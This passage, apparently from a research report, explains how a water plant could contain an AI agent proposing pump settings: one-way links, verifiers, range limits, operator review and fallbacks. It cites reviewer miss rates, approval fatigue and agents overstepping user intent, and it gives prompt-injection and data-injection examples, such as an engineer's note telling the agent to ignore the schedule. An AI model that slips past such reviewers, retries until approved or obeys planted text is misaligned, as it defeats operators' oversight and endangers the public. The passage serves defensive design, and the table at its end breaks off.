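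The company can reduce the load by letting the guard release files that meet narrow rules. If the guard can decide 95% of cases, reviewing the other 100 files takes 500 minutes, a little more than one person's working day. Genomics England also varies its effort, sorting data into five tiers by the risk of identifying someone. OpenAI similarly advises that if too many routine agent commands need review, it is better to adjust what the sandbox permits than to teach the reviewer to approve them.

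The guard automatically releases 1,900 files a day based on its rules, so people should still inspect a sample. Sampling finds rare faults slowly. If 1 in 1,000 of the released files is bad and reviewers inspect 50 a day, they will find a bad one about every 20 days, and in that time the guard will have released about 38 bad files.

### Approval fatigue

Even when there are enough reviewers, they may decide poorly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the software replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier blocked 937 of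 the same commands (89%).

The testers got worse over time, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because they missed most of these commands even at the start, fatigue explains only part of the problem, and more breaks would not be enough to fix it.

This kind of human review adds little to the classifier. People caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

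These results warrant caution because Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers, who weren't working on their own projects, had less to lose. A plant operator who knows the pumps might do much better. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two kinds of request differ in more than format, but the contrast suggests that the operator should review one complete schedule instead of 48 separate settings.

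### A second model as reviewer

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. The reviewer is separate because an agent under pressure to finish its task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer approves about 99% of real requests. In tests with artificial cases, it refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

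Performance on real cases may be lower. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate was partly a result of reducing false alarms. A quick first stage missed only 6.6% of these actions but also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Written limits on pump speeds would make that mistake less likely.

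Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool outputs from its reviewer, a classifier, so that neither the agent nor planted text can sway it towards approval. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it saw them. OpenAI's reviewer sees both, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. For the water plant, Anthropic's approach seems safer, because the reviewer can check the proposed settings against the plant's own limits without an explanation from the agent.

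Repeated attempts also make review less reliable. If a reviewer misses 10% of bad files and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three bad files gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. After 20 attempts, it is about 88%. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after 10 within the last 50 reviews. A staging area needs a similar limit on resubmissions.

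An AI reviewer can also be too lenient or too strict. The one that Ito and colleagues tested approved the table that singled out one pupil, and in an earlier trial it repeatedly rejected a researcher's analysis that the human expert then accepted. These are individual cases from a small study with one human checker, so they don't establish an error rate.

OpenAI warns that its reviewer comes with no guarantee and that testers misled it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the poor results of its human testers. That recommendation is compatible with those results if careful review by someone responsible for the system is much better than clicking through prompts. This is plausible, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test it.

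At the water plant, a second model could be allowed to refuse a file but not to release one. If it failed to refuse a bad file, the operator would still have to decide whether to release it. But the operator might check less carefully because a model had already looked. Ito and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave people reviews from three models, and several participants followed the majority. The plant could reduce the risk by having the operator record a decision before seeing the model's.

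## What do defence cross-domain solutions add to a one-way link?

Neither a data diode nor a staging area helps much if a hostile file takes control of the guard that checks it. Designers of defence networks have to plan for this, because foreign intelligence services have the resources to search for flaws in the guard's software. A cross-domain solution therefore divides the checking among several components, so that an attacker who controls one still can't send whatever they like across.

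*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, gives a detailed public account of how cross-domain solutions are designed. It contrasts them with ordinary network gateways, which usually consist of one device, allow many network services and control connections. A cross-domain solution uses several trusted subsystems, allows few services and controls what passes between applications.

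### From the agent's spreadsheet to the plant

Suppose the water plant builds such a pipeline for its return route, and the agent puts its 48 proposed pump settings in a spreadsheet. The file could pass through six stages:

1. **Protocol break.** A proxy ends the network connection from the agent's side, takes out the file and sends it on by a simpler protocol.
2. **Format check.** Software confirms that the file really is a spreadsheet of the permitted type and size.
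3. **Transformation.** A program reads the spreadsheet and writes the settings as 48 lines of plain text. The line "P07 1150 06:30" means that Pump 7 should run at 1,150 revolutions per minute from half past six.
4. **Independent verification.** A separate component checks that every line has exactly this form.
5. **Policy check.** The guard compares the values with the plant's limits. The line "P07 9999 31:75" has the right form, but no day has a 31st hour.
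6. **Release.** The operator reviews the settings, and the release program copies the accepted lines to the plant.

The proxies around a diode already perform a protocol break, which is also a defence in itself. A malformed packet can exploit a flaw in a computer's networking software before anyone opens the file inside it. If a proxy ends the connection and builds new packets, the malformed ones never reach the plant. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, adds that the break should use a simple transport mechanism. A complicated one would again leave many places for flaws in the plant's receiving software.

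### Why one component rewrites and another verifies

A modern spreadsheet file is a compressed archive of smaller files. The transforming program has to unpack the archive and interpret each part to work out what the cells contain. This takes a lot of code, and a flaw anywhere in that code could let an attacker take over the program with a malicious file.

The verifier's task is much simpler. Each line it receives should have 14 characters, with a "P" at the start, spaces in the fourth and ninth places, a colon in the twelfth, and digits everywhere else. The whole schedule is 672 characters, excluding line breaks. The verifier can read the characters one at a time and reject the file at the first mismatch. It needs no code to handle archives or formulas, and an engineer could read all of it in one sitting.

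An attacker who controls the transforming program can make it write anything, but the verifier will pass only lines in the permitted form. The attacker can therefore send false pump settings but not a harmful file, and the false settings must still get past the policy check and the operator. If one program did both the transforming and the verifying, an attacker who controlled it could skip the verification.

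This protection depends on using a simple format between the transforming program and the verifier. If the program produced a new spreadsheet, the verifier would need its own spreadsheet software, which might have the same flaws. David Tutin of Glasswall, which sells transformation software, describes converting complex file types into simple ones whose form a machine can verify.

Tutin credits this "transform and verify" approach to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's pattern for importing data. Glasswall's version transforms files in software and verifies them with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. An ordinary processor takes its instructions from memory, so certain flaws let an attacker's data run as instructions. A chip that contains only circuits for comparing characters has no program for the attacker to replace.

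Hardware can still enforce the wrong rules if an engineer configures the chip to accept data it should reject. Anyone who can load a new configuration can also change what passes, so at the water plant the configuration port would have to be unreachable from the agent's network.

### What happens to one document

Pump settings fit into short lines, but people also send reports, drawings and photographs. Cross-domain solutions often handle these with content disarm and reconstruction, which takes a file apart, discards what the rules don't allow and builds a new file from the rest.

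Suppose a contractor sends the plant a report on Pump 7 as a word-processor document. The exact treatment depends on the product and the policy, but it might be as follows:

| Part of the report | Treatment | What reaches the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Macro, a small program inside the document | Discard | Nothing |
| Author's name and editing history | Discard | Nothing |
| Embedded spreadsheet of vibration readings | Extract and process as a separate file | A table of values without formulas |
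| Photograph of a worn bearing | Decode and save again in a permitted format | Nearly the same picture in a new file |
| Headings and layout | Rebuild from permitted elements | A similar, perhaps plainer, page |
| Paragraphs of text | Copy into the new document | Every word |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes the method as removing whatever doesn't conform to the specification of the file's type. This may not remove macros, because some word-processor formats allow them, so the plant's policy has to ban them separately. The centre also recommends extracting files from archives and other documents and processing each one individually. Otherwise the spreadsheet embedded in the contractor's report could cross without its own check.

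Reconstruction's great advantage is that it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It discards the macro whether or not anyone has seen it before, while a malware scanner looks for known code or suspicious behaviour and can miss something new. Reconstruction therefore suits isolated networks, where, as Tutin points out, staff find it hard to keep software up to date.

The method also preserves mistakes and lies. If the contractor writes that Pump 7 can safely run at 1,800 revolutions per minute when its limit is 1,300, the wrong number arrives in a clean file. A sentence telling an AI model to ignore its instructions would arrive too. The method is meant to work this way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants the new file to be "semantically equivalent" to the old one, with the same business information but different underlying data. Prompt injection survives because it depends on the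 meaning of the words, whereas malware usually depends on how software processes the file's structure, which reconstruction changes.

Converting a document to plain text removes the formatting that conceals a hidden instruction, like the one in David C's example of a CV, so a human reviewer has a chance to notice it. An agent reading the same text would still see the instruction.

### Rules for the whole arrangement

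The checks are useful only if every file has to go through them. Several of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's design principles concern how the parts fit together.

A cross-domain solution blocks everything by default, so its rules describe the expected traffic that may pass. A list of forbidden file types would instead let through any type its author hadn't thought of. The same default applies to faults, so if the plant's verifier crashes, files should wait until someone repairs it. That delay could be dangerous for a hospital sending urgent test results, but the water plant can keep pumping without the agent's file.

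There should also be no way around the checks. This requires locked doors and trustworthy staff, and the solution must also decrypt encrypted data so that the guard can inspect it. The owner has to accept that the guard then holds readable copies of everything that crosses, which makes it a more attractive target.

Imports and exports should take physically separate paths, each with its own filters. At the plant, the inward filters would screen for harmful content and unsafe settings, and the outward filters for network diagrams, control logic and other data that should stay inside. A single filter for both directions would need both sets of rules.

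Layers of checking should also be independent of one another. Suppose two scanners each miss 10% of harmful files. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%.

Now suppose both scanners open files with the same software library, and a fault in it causes both to miss the same 5% of harmful files. For each scanner to miss 10% in total, it must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining files. If those misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

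0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%.

The second scanner then cuts the misses by about half instead of nine-tenths. This is why the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends different platforms, operating systems and software along the data path in larger systems. It also wants designs to be as simple as possible, which conflicts with using varied products because each extra one needs patching and gives attackers another possible way in. A small water company might therefore be safer with two well-maintained layers than with five neglected ones.

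The final assumption is that some component will fail or fall under an attacker's control. The centre writes that this should not compromise the whole solution or the more trusted network. It also applies this to supporting systems, including logs and clocks. The water plant, for example, relies on its clock to reject last month's approved settings, so the agent's side must not be able to change the time.

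A "diode sandwich" applies this assumption to the checking software by placing it in a zone between two diodes. If both diodes point towards the plant, a file that takes over the checker can't send data back to its author over the link. The checker could still pass something harmful to the plant, so the verifier should be a separate component.

The US National Security Agency's similar programme, Raise the Bar, sets requirements for cross-domain solutions on US national security systems. Much of the detail is restricted, but its public summary uses the acronym RAIN: redundant, always invoked, independent implementations, non-bypassable. "Always invoked" means that the filters check every file, including those from a trusted sender. At the water plant, the verifier would still check every proposal from the agent, even after a year of good ones.

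The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a cross-domain solution will probably cost much more to operate than other systems of similar size. It suggests looking for ways to avoid building a new one, such as using an existing solution or changing working practices to transfer less data.

### The UK's new approach

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used to assess cross-domain solutions against 13 security principles. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reports that the agency developed the principles through pilots with public and private organisations and tests by commercial laboratories. Each principle described the protection a solution should give against a type of attack. The agency also published separate design patterns for importing and exporting data.

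In May 2026 the NCSC replaced much of this. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) now presents cross domain as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows. The introduction rejects the picture of cross domain as "a single appliance which sits between two networks" and removes all risk. A designer begins with the data the business needs to move, the systems involved and the likely threats. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the result as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust.

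For the water company, this would mean looking beyond the two staging areas. The outward pipeline would begin with the program that selects readings from the historian, because a bad selection there could expose sensitive data that no later check would detect. The inward pipeline would extend to the pump controllers, which can enforce their own speed limits if a bad setting passes every earlier check. A device in the middle of the pipeline could meet its full specification and still leave these two points unprotected.

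According to Digital Watch, the NCSC links the change to more capable and persistent attackers, the greater exposure of critical national infrastructure, supply chain weaknesses, and unknown vulnerabilities, including those that AI helps attackers discover. The NCSC expects attackers to be able to exploit flaws that nobody has yet fixed, and to combine several in one attack. If they can, relying on one product is risky, however well tested it is. A pipeline with separate components makes the attacker find more flaws, as long as the components don't share the same flaws.

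Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that six new design principles replace the older 13 and that the NCSC no longer recommends the older set for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch notes that the older principles remain part of the agency's assurance scheme in the medium term, while the agency deprecates and gradually replaces the import and export patterns. A company could therefore design a system around the new principles but buy parts for it that laboratories assessed against the old ones.

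The case for "transform and verify" still holds, even though its original pattern is being phased out. It relies on the transforming program being complicated and the verifying program being simple, and that hasn't changed. If AI makes flaws easier to find, the case gets stronger, because the transforming program has much more code in which to find them.

The new advice is also for a wider audience, as the NCSC addresses any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer great harm from one. A water company could easily fit that description. Osborne Clarke mentions a promise of template patterns and further advice on choosing technology, so this practical help was not yet available when the guidance came out. techUK's *Cross domain* (2026), which announced a briefing on 1 October 2026, invited technology companies to discuss uses outside defence and help shape the next stages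 of the work.

### Which parts work for an agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives fixed-format messages between military systems as one example of what cross-domain solutions carry. Every field in these messages has a known place and a limited set of values. One field can hold the message's classification, which the guard compares with what the destination may receive. For exports of highly formatted text, GCSB requires checks on classification markings, the type of data in each field and the range of its values. The agent's pump settings resemble these messages, so the pipeline suits them well.

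Defence engineers built these pipelines to process the files that officers write in word processors. An agent can write its settings directly as 14-character lines, so the plant can refuse spreadsheets and remove the transforming program, which is the most complicated part of the pipeline. The plant should keep the verifier, because the agent may make mistakes or follow planted instructions.

Free text is much harder to check. Suppose the agent also sends a page explaining why Pump 7 should slow down. A verifier can limit the page's length and characters, but it can't determine whether the explanation is true or whether it would mislead the operator. Text leaving the protected system poses a similar problem. GCSB warns that free text can contain hidden data, and that facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. If software can't determine a text's classification, GCSB wants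 a trusted person to decide.

Human review is a weak fallback for text written by agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. The operator could reasonably read one explanation a day, but a company whose agents write 2,000 files a day would have to limit free text or let much of it cross without careful reading.

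Code has a similar problem. A checker can confirm that a file is valid Python, but a valid program can still delete a database. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will do a particular thing. Reconstruction could remove comments and tidy the layout, but it would have to preserve what the program does, including any harm. The plant can avoid the problem by keeping its own control program and accepting only new values for it. A software company that wants code from the agent can't do that, so it has to test the code in isolation and review it.

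GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025) links the risk of a transfer to how much confidence an agency can have in its filters. The water company should have high confidence in the check on its settings but low confidence in any check on the explanation. It could therefore send only the settings into the plant and show the operator the explanation on a separate screen in the business network.

The Australian guidance also bears on agents that work by looking at a screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. Some cross-domain solutions let a person view one network from a computer on another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre accepts designs in which someone on the more trusted side views a less trusted system. It says the reverse, "browse-up", should never give an untrusted computer access to classified systems, because that computer could record the display and insert commands. An agent on the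 business network with a remote desktop inside the plant would be in much the same position. It could see whatever was on the screen and click on anything it could reach, even though no files would cross.

Under the same guidance, designers should trace "cascaded connections", the further links that data can follow after it crosses. If an agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers, readings that the plant releases to the business network may reach that provider within seconds. When the water company decides which columns to export, it should treat the provider as a recipient too.

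### Enforcement outside the agent's computer

A guard on the agent's own machine breaks the rule against bypasses if the agent can take control of that machine. Some recent designs therefore move enforcement to a separate processor. NVIDIA sells one called BlueField, a data processing unit that handles networking for its host computer and has its own memory and software. NVIDIA says BlueField's security functions are enforced in hardware and independent of the workload, unlike tools that rely on the host's software.

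Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX* describes a version that NVIDIA launched in May 2026. Two of its software libraries intercept file and network traffic and can inspect it or enforce a policy. A third examines the host's memory and reports to an outside security system. The processor can refuse an agent's request itself or leave the response to that system.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published within a few weeks in the summer of 2026 as evidence that where controls are placed matters. In September, NVIDIA launched an agent safety platform that combines software containment with independent hardware monitoring (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*). A monitor that raises an alarm after a file has left the plant can help investigators, but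 a guard must be able to block the file.

A separate processor is an improvement over a guard on the host, because an agent that gains full control of its computer doesn't automatically control the processor too. But the processor is programmable and runs a lot of software, so it isn't as simple as a chip that checks 14 characters. It also carries traffic in both directions, unlike a diode, and if the agent's traffic is encrypted before it arrives, the processor can't check the contents without a way to decrypt them. The water company could use one to restrict what the agent reaches on the business network. It would still want the one-way link and the verifier at the edge of the plant, where they keep working even if the agent's machine and the processor both fail.

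## What has industrial control learned, and what do agencies now advise for AI?

Control engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, named after the American university where it originated. It sorts them into levels by how close they are to the physical equipment. At the water plant, the levels would be:

| Level | What it contains | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Pumps, valves and flow meters |
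| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that holds Pump 7 at its set speed |
| 2 | Local supervision | The operator's screens for one pumping station |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | The historian, with readings from the whole plant |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers and the agent |

In a plant with well-separated networks, traffic crosses one boundary at a time, so an attacker who takes over an office computer must still cross several more boundaries to reach a pump.

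The most important boundary is between levels 3 and 4. Many plants put a buffer network there, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ). Office computers and plant machines both connect to servers in the DMZ, but not directly to each other. If an attacker takes over one of those servers, the plant's machines are still behind another boundary. The water plant's two staging areas would be better placed in the DMZ than among the office computers.

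The levels protect only equipment that is behind them. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The most common way in was a controller connected straight to a cellular modem. Such a controller belongs at level 1, but the modem puts it on the internet, bypassing any gateway between the plant and the office.

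### Copying the historian outwards

Analysts and agents both want to search a plant's past readings. If they query the historian directly, they need a live two-way connection to level 3, and a badly written query could slow a system that operators rely on. A unidirectional gateway avoids this by combining a data diode with software that maintains a copy of the historian outside the plant:

1. Software on the plant's side reads new values from the historian.
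2. It sends them through the diode.
3. Software on the far side writes them into a second historian in the buffer network.
4. Analysts and the agent query the second historian.

Suppose the agent requests Pump 7's speed at 6 a.m. on each day in March. The second historian returns the readings without sending anything to the plant. An attacker who took control of this copy could steal its readings or falsify what the agent sees, but could not reach the original through the gateway.

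*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's NCSC published with seven partners in January 2026, recommends this arrangement. The simplest version it accepts uses network rules and a protocol that needs no replies. For plants that face greater threats, it suggests considering a hardware diode, because a configuration mistake can't let data flow back through it.

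*CI Fortify* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on isolating vital systems, warns that a diode can harm a plant's operation by dropping handshakes, the opening exchanges in which two computers agree to communicate. Engineers therefore need to know which systems depend on replies before they install a diode.

The company also must decide how much to copy. A full copy of the historian might include every sensor and years of engineers' comments, far more than an agent needs to plan pump speeds. The daily file of agreed columns is safer for the water plant because a guard can check it against a short list. A copied historian makes more sense when analysts can't predict what they will need to ask, and even then the plant can leave out data they have no reason to see.

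### The guidance of December 2025

The guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 applies these practices to AI. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It defines agents broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and starts actions on its own. Most of its advice concerns AI systems in general, but it adds that error checking can help keep agents' outputs within expected bounds.

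The agencies place language models and agents on business networks, which are levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, and predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3. This describes typical use and isn't a rule. It may be changing, since Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) reports that Emerson, a large control-system vendor, has added agents to its Ovation product line.

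The agencies prefer "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers" to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route for attackers. The water plant's export already follows this advice. The agencies don't insist on a hardware diode or specify what an audit of the buffer should include. The water plant's logs, hashes and signed approvals would be one reasonable interpretation.

The agencies' advice on control depends on what the AI can do. If it only makes recommendations, the plant can put them through its existing process for approving changes. If it influences control directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it, and the AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. For these reasons, the agencies want to limit active control without a human in the loop. They don't forbid active control altogether. Where AI changes a controller's logic, they suggest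 safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

Several other recommendations would affect the water plant:

- **Need.** The company should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. This is a serious question here, because conventional optimisation software can also schedule pumps, and its results are easier to reproduce.
- **Testing.** The AI should run on test equipment before it has any role in the working plant.
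- **Logging.** The agent should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or ordinary machine, so that investigators can tell which changes began with it.
- **Vendors' AI.** Some plant equipment now has built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The company should ask whether the equipment works without one and whether operators can turn the AI off. Otherwise a new controller could open a route around the gateway.

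All of this advice is voluntary, and it rests on the agencies' judgement rather than on trials comparing designs. The case against a live connection has become stronger since then. In a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, AI models got from a compromised perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*).

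### What still has to get in

The advice in the two 2026 documents on plant connections covers an agent's return file like any other inbound data, though neither document is specifically about AI. The NCSC wants every connection to be opened from inside the plant. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, notes that plants mostly push data out and treats heavy inbound traffic, particularly commands from outside, as a possible sign of poor separation. Zero trust means that a system trusts no user or device merely because of where it is on the network, and that its designers assume an attacker has already got in.

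But every plant also needs to bring files in. Its computers need security updates, its controllers occasionally need new programs, and at the water plant the pumps need the agent's settings. Without an official route for these files, someone will carry them in by hand.

Stuxnet is the best-known example of malware reaching an isolated control system. Researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but files still had to enter, and most analysts believe that people brought the malware in on removable media. The checks on carried media failed to stop it.

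The water plant would have the same weakness if it installed an outward diode but let contractors bring updates on USB sticks. For removable media, CISA recommends encryption, signature checks, limits on who may use the media, regular audits and staff training. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the machines that scan USB sticks for malware may miss updates while a plant is isolated. A single well-checked electronic route may therefore be safer than a ban on inbound connections that staff get around every week, but only if the company also closes the informal routes, because otherwise it has added another way in.

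The NCSC doesn't count such a route as cross domain if a diode brings in untrusted content and software on the plant's side then makes it safe. At a minimum, it expects hardware to verify the content's structure. It also advises against a common design, which it calls an "anti-pattern", that has a diode in each direction and relies on software on the trusted side to process untrusted content and manage the exchange. At the water plant, the verifier for the 14-character lines should therefore be a chip that checks each line before any plant software reads it.

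The right checks depend on what is entering the plant. For updates to security software, CISA recommends that a staging server in the buffer network download each update and push it into the plant, so that the plant's computers never contact the vendor. A signature can show that an update came from the vendor, but attackers have sometimes compromised vendors' own updates. The plant should therefore also test each update on a spare machine if it can.

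Engineering files are harder to check because they contain the programs that controllers run. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), US agencies report that attackers interfered with these files at several organisations, and that a few suffered disruption and financial loss. CISA describes a formal process for changing such programs, in which people review the engineering, safety, operation and maintenance of each proposed change before a manager authorises it. Staff back up the whole system immediately before and after the change, and can later compare the running program with the backup.

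That process is too slow for a pump schedule that changes every day. The water plant can use it once to approve a range of safe settings, then let the daily file vary only within that range. Any change to the range requires another full review.

### Limits on each setting

The agencies ask for safe operating bounds but leave the figures to each plant. Suppose the engineers allow Pump 7 to run at 600 to 1,300 revolutions per minute (rpm) and limit changes in its speed to 300 rpm from one half-hour to the next. The rate limit matters because a sudden change in flow can send a pressure wave down a pipe and burst it. For further protection, the controller spreads each permitted change over several minutes.

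Here is how the checks would treat four proposals for half past six:

| Speed now | Proposed speed | Range check | Rate check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,800 | Fails | Fails, a change of 900 | Refused |
| 700 | 1,250 | Passes | Fails, a change of 550 | Refused |
| 900 | 1,150 | Passes | Passes, a change of 250 | Goes to the operator |
| 900 | 900 | Passes | Passes, no change | Goes to the operator |

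The rate check has to use the pump's actual speed. If it only compared lines within the agent's file, it would miss a jump between the current speed and the first line. A program inside the plant should run the check, because the agent's copy of the readings may be hours old or wrong.

The limits also need protection from the program that loads the settings. CISA describes read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. The loading program could be allowed to write Pump 7's speed but only to read its maximum. Otherwise, a faulty or compromised program could raise the maximum and then load an unsafe speed.

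Now suppose that the third proposal is correct and the fourth is a mistake. The town uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour during the day. At 1,150 revolutions per minute, Pump 7 supplies 460, and a reservoir provides the rest. The agent underestimates demand and leaves the pump at its night speed of 900. If flow falls in proportion to speed, the pump supplies:

460 × 900 ÷ 1,150 = 360 cubic metres an hour.

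The reservoir holds 1,000 cubic metres above its minimum safe level. With the correct setting, it loses 40 cubic metres an hour and would take 25 hours to reach that level, so it can refill overnight. The wrong setting raises the loss to 140 cubic metres an hour, and the reservoir reaches its minimum safe level in about seven hours, early in the afternoon.

Both checks let the wrong setting through. Tighter limits wouldn't solve this, because 900 is the right speed at night. The engineers could catch this particular error by adding a rule that uses forecast demand and the reservoir's level. But the rule would depend on the forecast being right, and as the plant adds more such rules, it gets closer to writing its own scheduling program.

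### The operator's decision

The operator knows about things the limits don't reflect, such as a burst main, a hot afternoon or a festival in town. To use that knowledge, the operator needs to see the schedule's likely result as well as the speeds. The mistake could easily be missed in a list of 48 permitted speeds but would be obvious in a graph of the predicted reservoir level. The plant should calculate the graph itself, because a prediction from the agent would probably contain the same error as its schedule.

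The operator's screen can also be wrong. The advisory on the Iranian-affiliated attacks reports that the attackers manipulated the data on operators' displays, as Stuxnet had done years earlier. An operator who compares the agent's proposal with false readings may approve a bad schedule even after a careful review. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. At the water plant, someone could read the gauge at the reservoir, or a separate level sensor could send its readings to the control room over its own cable.

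The NCSC also advises that analytics systems should observe a plant and not command it. The water plant's agent meets that standard only as long as the operator actually decides whether to release each schedule. If the company began releasing every schedule that fell within the limits, the agent would in practice control the pumps, even without a live connection to them.

### When the agent is wrong or absent

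The last protection must not depend on the agent, the gateway or a correct decision by the operator. At the water plant, this could be a level switch in the reservoir, connected directly to Pump 7's controller. When the water falls to a set level above the minimum, the controller ignores the schedule, gradually raises the pump to a safe fixed speed and sounds an alarm. The town would keep its water, and the company would pay for some extra electricity.

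The plant also needs a plan for days when no acceptable file arrives. Its engineers could store standard weekday and weekend schedules, and the controllers would load one if the operator had accepted nothing by midnight. Repeating the agent's last schedule would be simpler but riskier, because Sunday's settings may not suit Monday's demand. CISA and its partners also advise setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. For example, after three refused schedules in a week, the water company might stop using the agent until someone had found the cause.

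Each step therefore stops a different kind of harm:

| Step | Harm it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Outward copy through a diode | Commands that enter the plant through the export link | False readings and planted text, which travel outwards to the agent |
| Proposal in fixed 14-character lines | Programs and malformed files | Any wrong speed in the right format |
| Range limit | Speeds that could damage the pump | A wrong speed within the range |
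| Rate limit | Sudden changes that could burst a pipe | Slow changes, or no change when the town needs one |
| Operator's decision | Schedules that don't suit the day's conditions | Errors that the operator overlooks or a false display hides |
| Level switch and standard schedule | A dangerously low reservoir, or a day without a plan | Higher electricity costs, and failures of the switch itself |

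A fallback is useful only if people can operate it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Water companies may well need those skills. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026) reports that the effects of the attacks included manual operation and boil-water notices, although CISA said that none had caused significant disruption. The plant could run without the agent for one day each month, which would keep the operators in practice and show whether the standard schedules still suited the town.

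Some absences could last much longer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* encourages operators to prepare to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. The NCSC accepts that hardware-enforced outward flows can sometimes continue safely during isolation, so a diode might let the water plant keep exporting readings. The agent could then keep analysing the pumps, but the inward route would be closed, so the plant would have to run on its own schedules until the isolation ended.

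## How do poisoned files get across?

The water plant's speed limits and level switch are there because a bad file will sometimes get through. Some bad files are accidents, but a poisoned file is one that somebody has written or altered to cause harm on the other side of a boundary. It may do this through the program that opens it, the agent that reads it, or the decision that someone bases on it. A check that works well against one of these may do nothing against the others.

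### Programs, agents and decisions

A file that contains a macro, or a malformed part that triggers a flaw, can harm the program that opens it. The harm comes from the file's structure, so it helps to scan the file, rebuild it by content disarm and reconstruction, or accept only a plain format such as the 14-character line.

Planted instructions survive rebuilding because they are ordinary text. For example, the plant's export might include a column of engineers' notes, one of which tells the agent to disregard the night-time schedule. The note does harm only if the agent treats it as part of its task. The guard can remove the whole column, or a model can screen the notes for text that looks like an instruction. Limits on what the agent may do also help, because they work whether or not the planted text is detected.

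Some misleading text contains no instructions that conflict with the user's request. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this data injection. In one example, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds a guide in a fake repository, it may install harmful software while doing what the user asked. A filter that looks for text at odds with the task would find little to flag. Limiting which sources the agent may install from would help more.

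False data can lead the agent to a bad decision even when the file passes checks on its format, values and hash. Suppose the town uses 500 cubic metres of water an hour, but someone has tampered with the flow meter so that it reads 400. The export has the right columns, every value is within its normal range, and the hash matches because nobody changed the file after the plant created it. The agent will plan too little pumping even if it makes no mistakes.

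The guard can catch this by comparing readings that should agree. Pump 7 supplied 460 cubic metres in the hour and the reservoir fell by 40, so the town must have drawn:

460 + 40 = 500 cubic metres.

The meter's reading is 100 too low. The comparison can't show whether the cause is tampering, a broken meter or a burst main upstream of it, but any of the three is a good reason to hold the file. False readings that agree with one another would pass the comparison, so at least one reading should reach the guard by a separate route.

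| What the file acts on | Example at the water plant | Checks that help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
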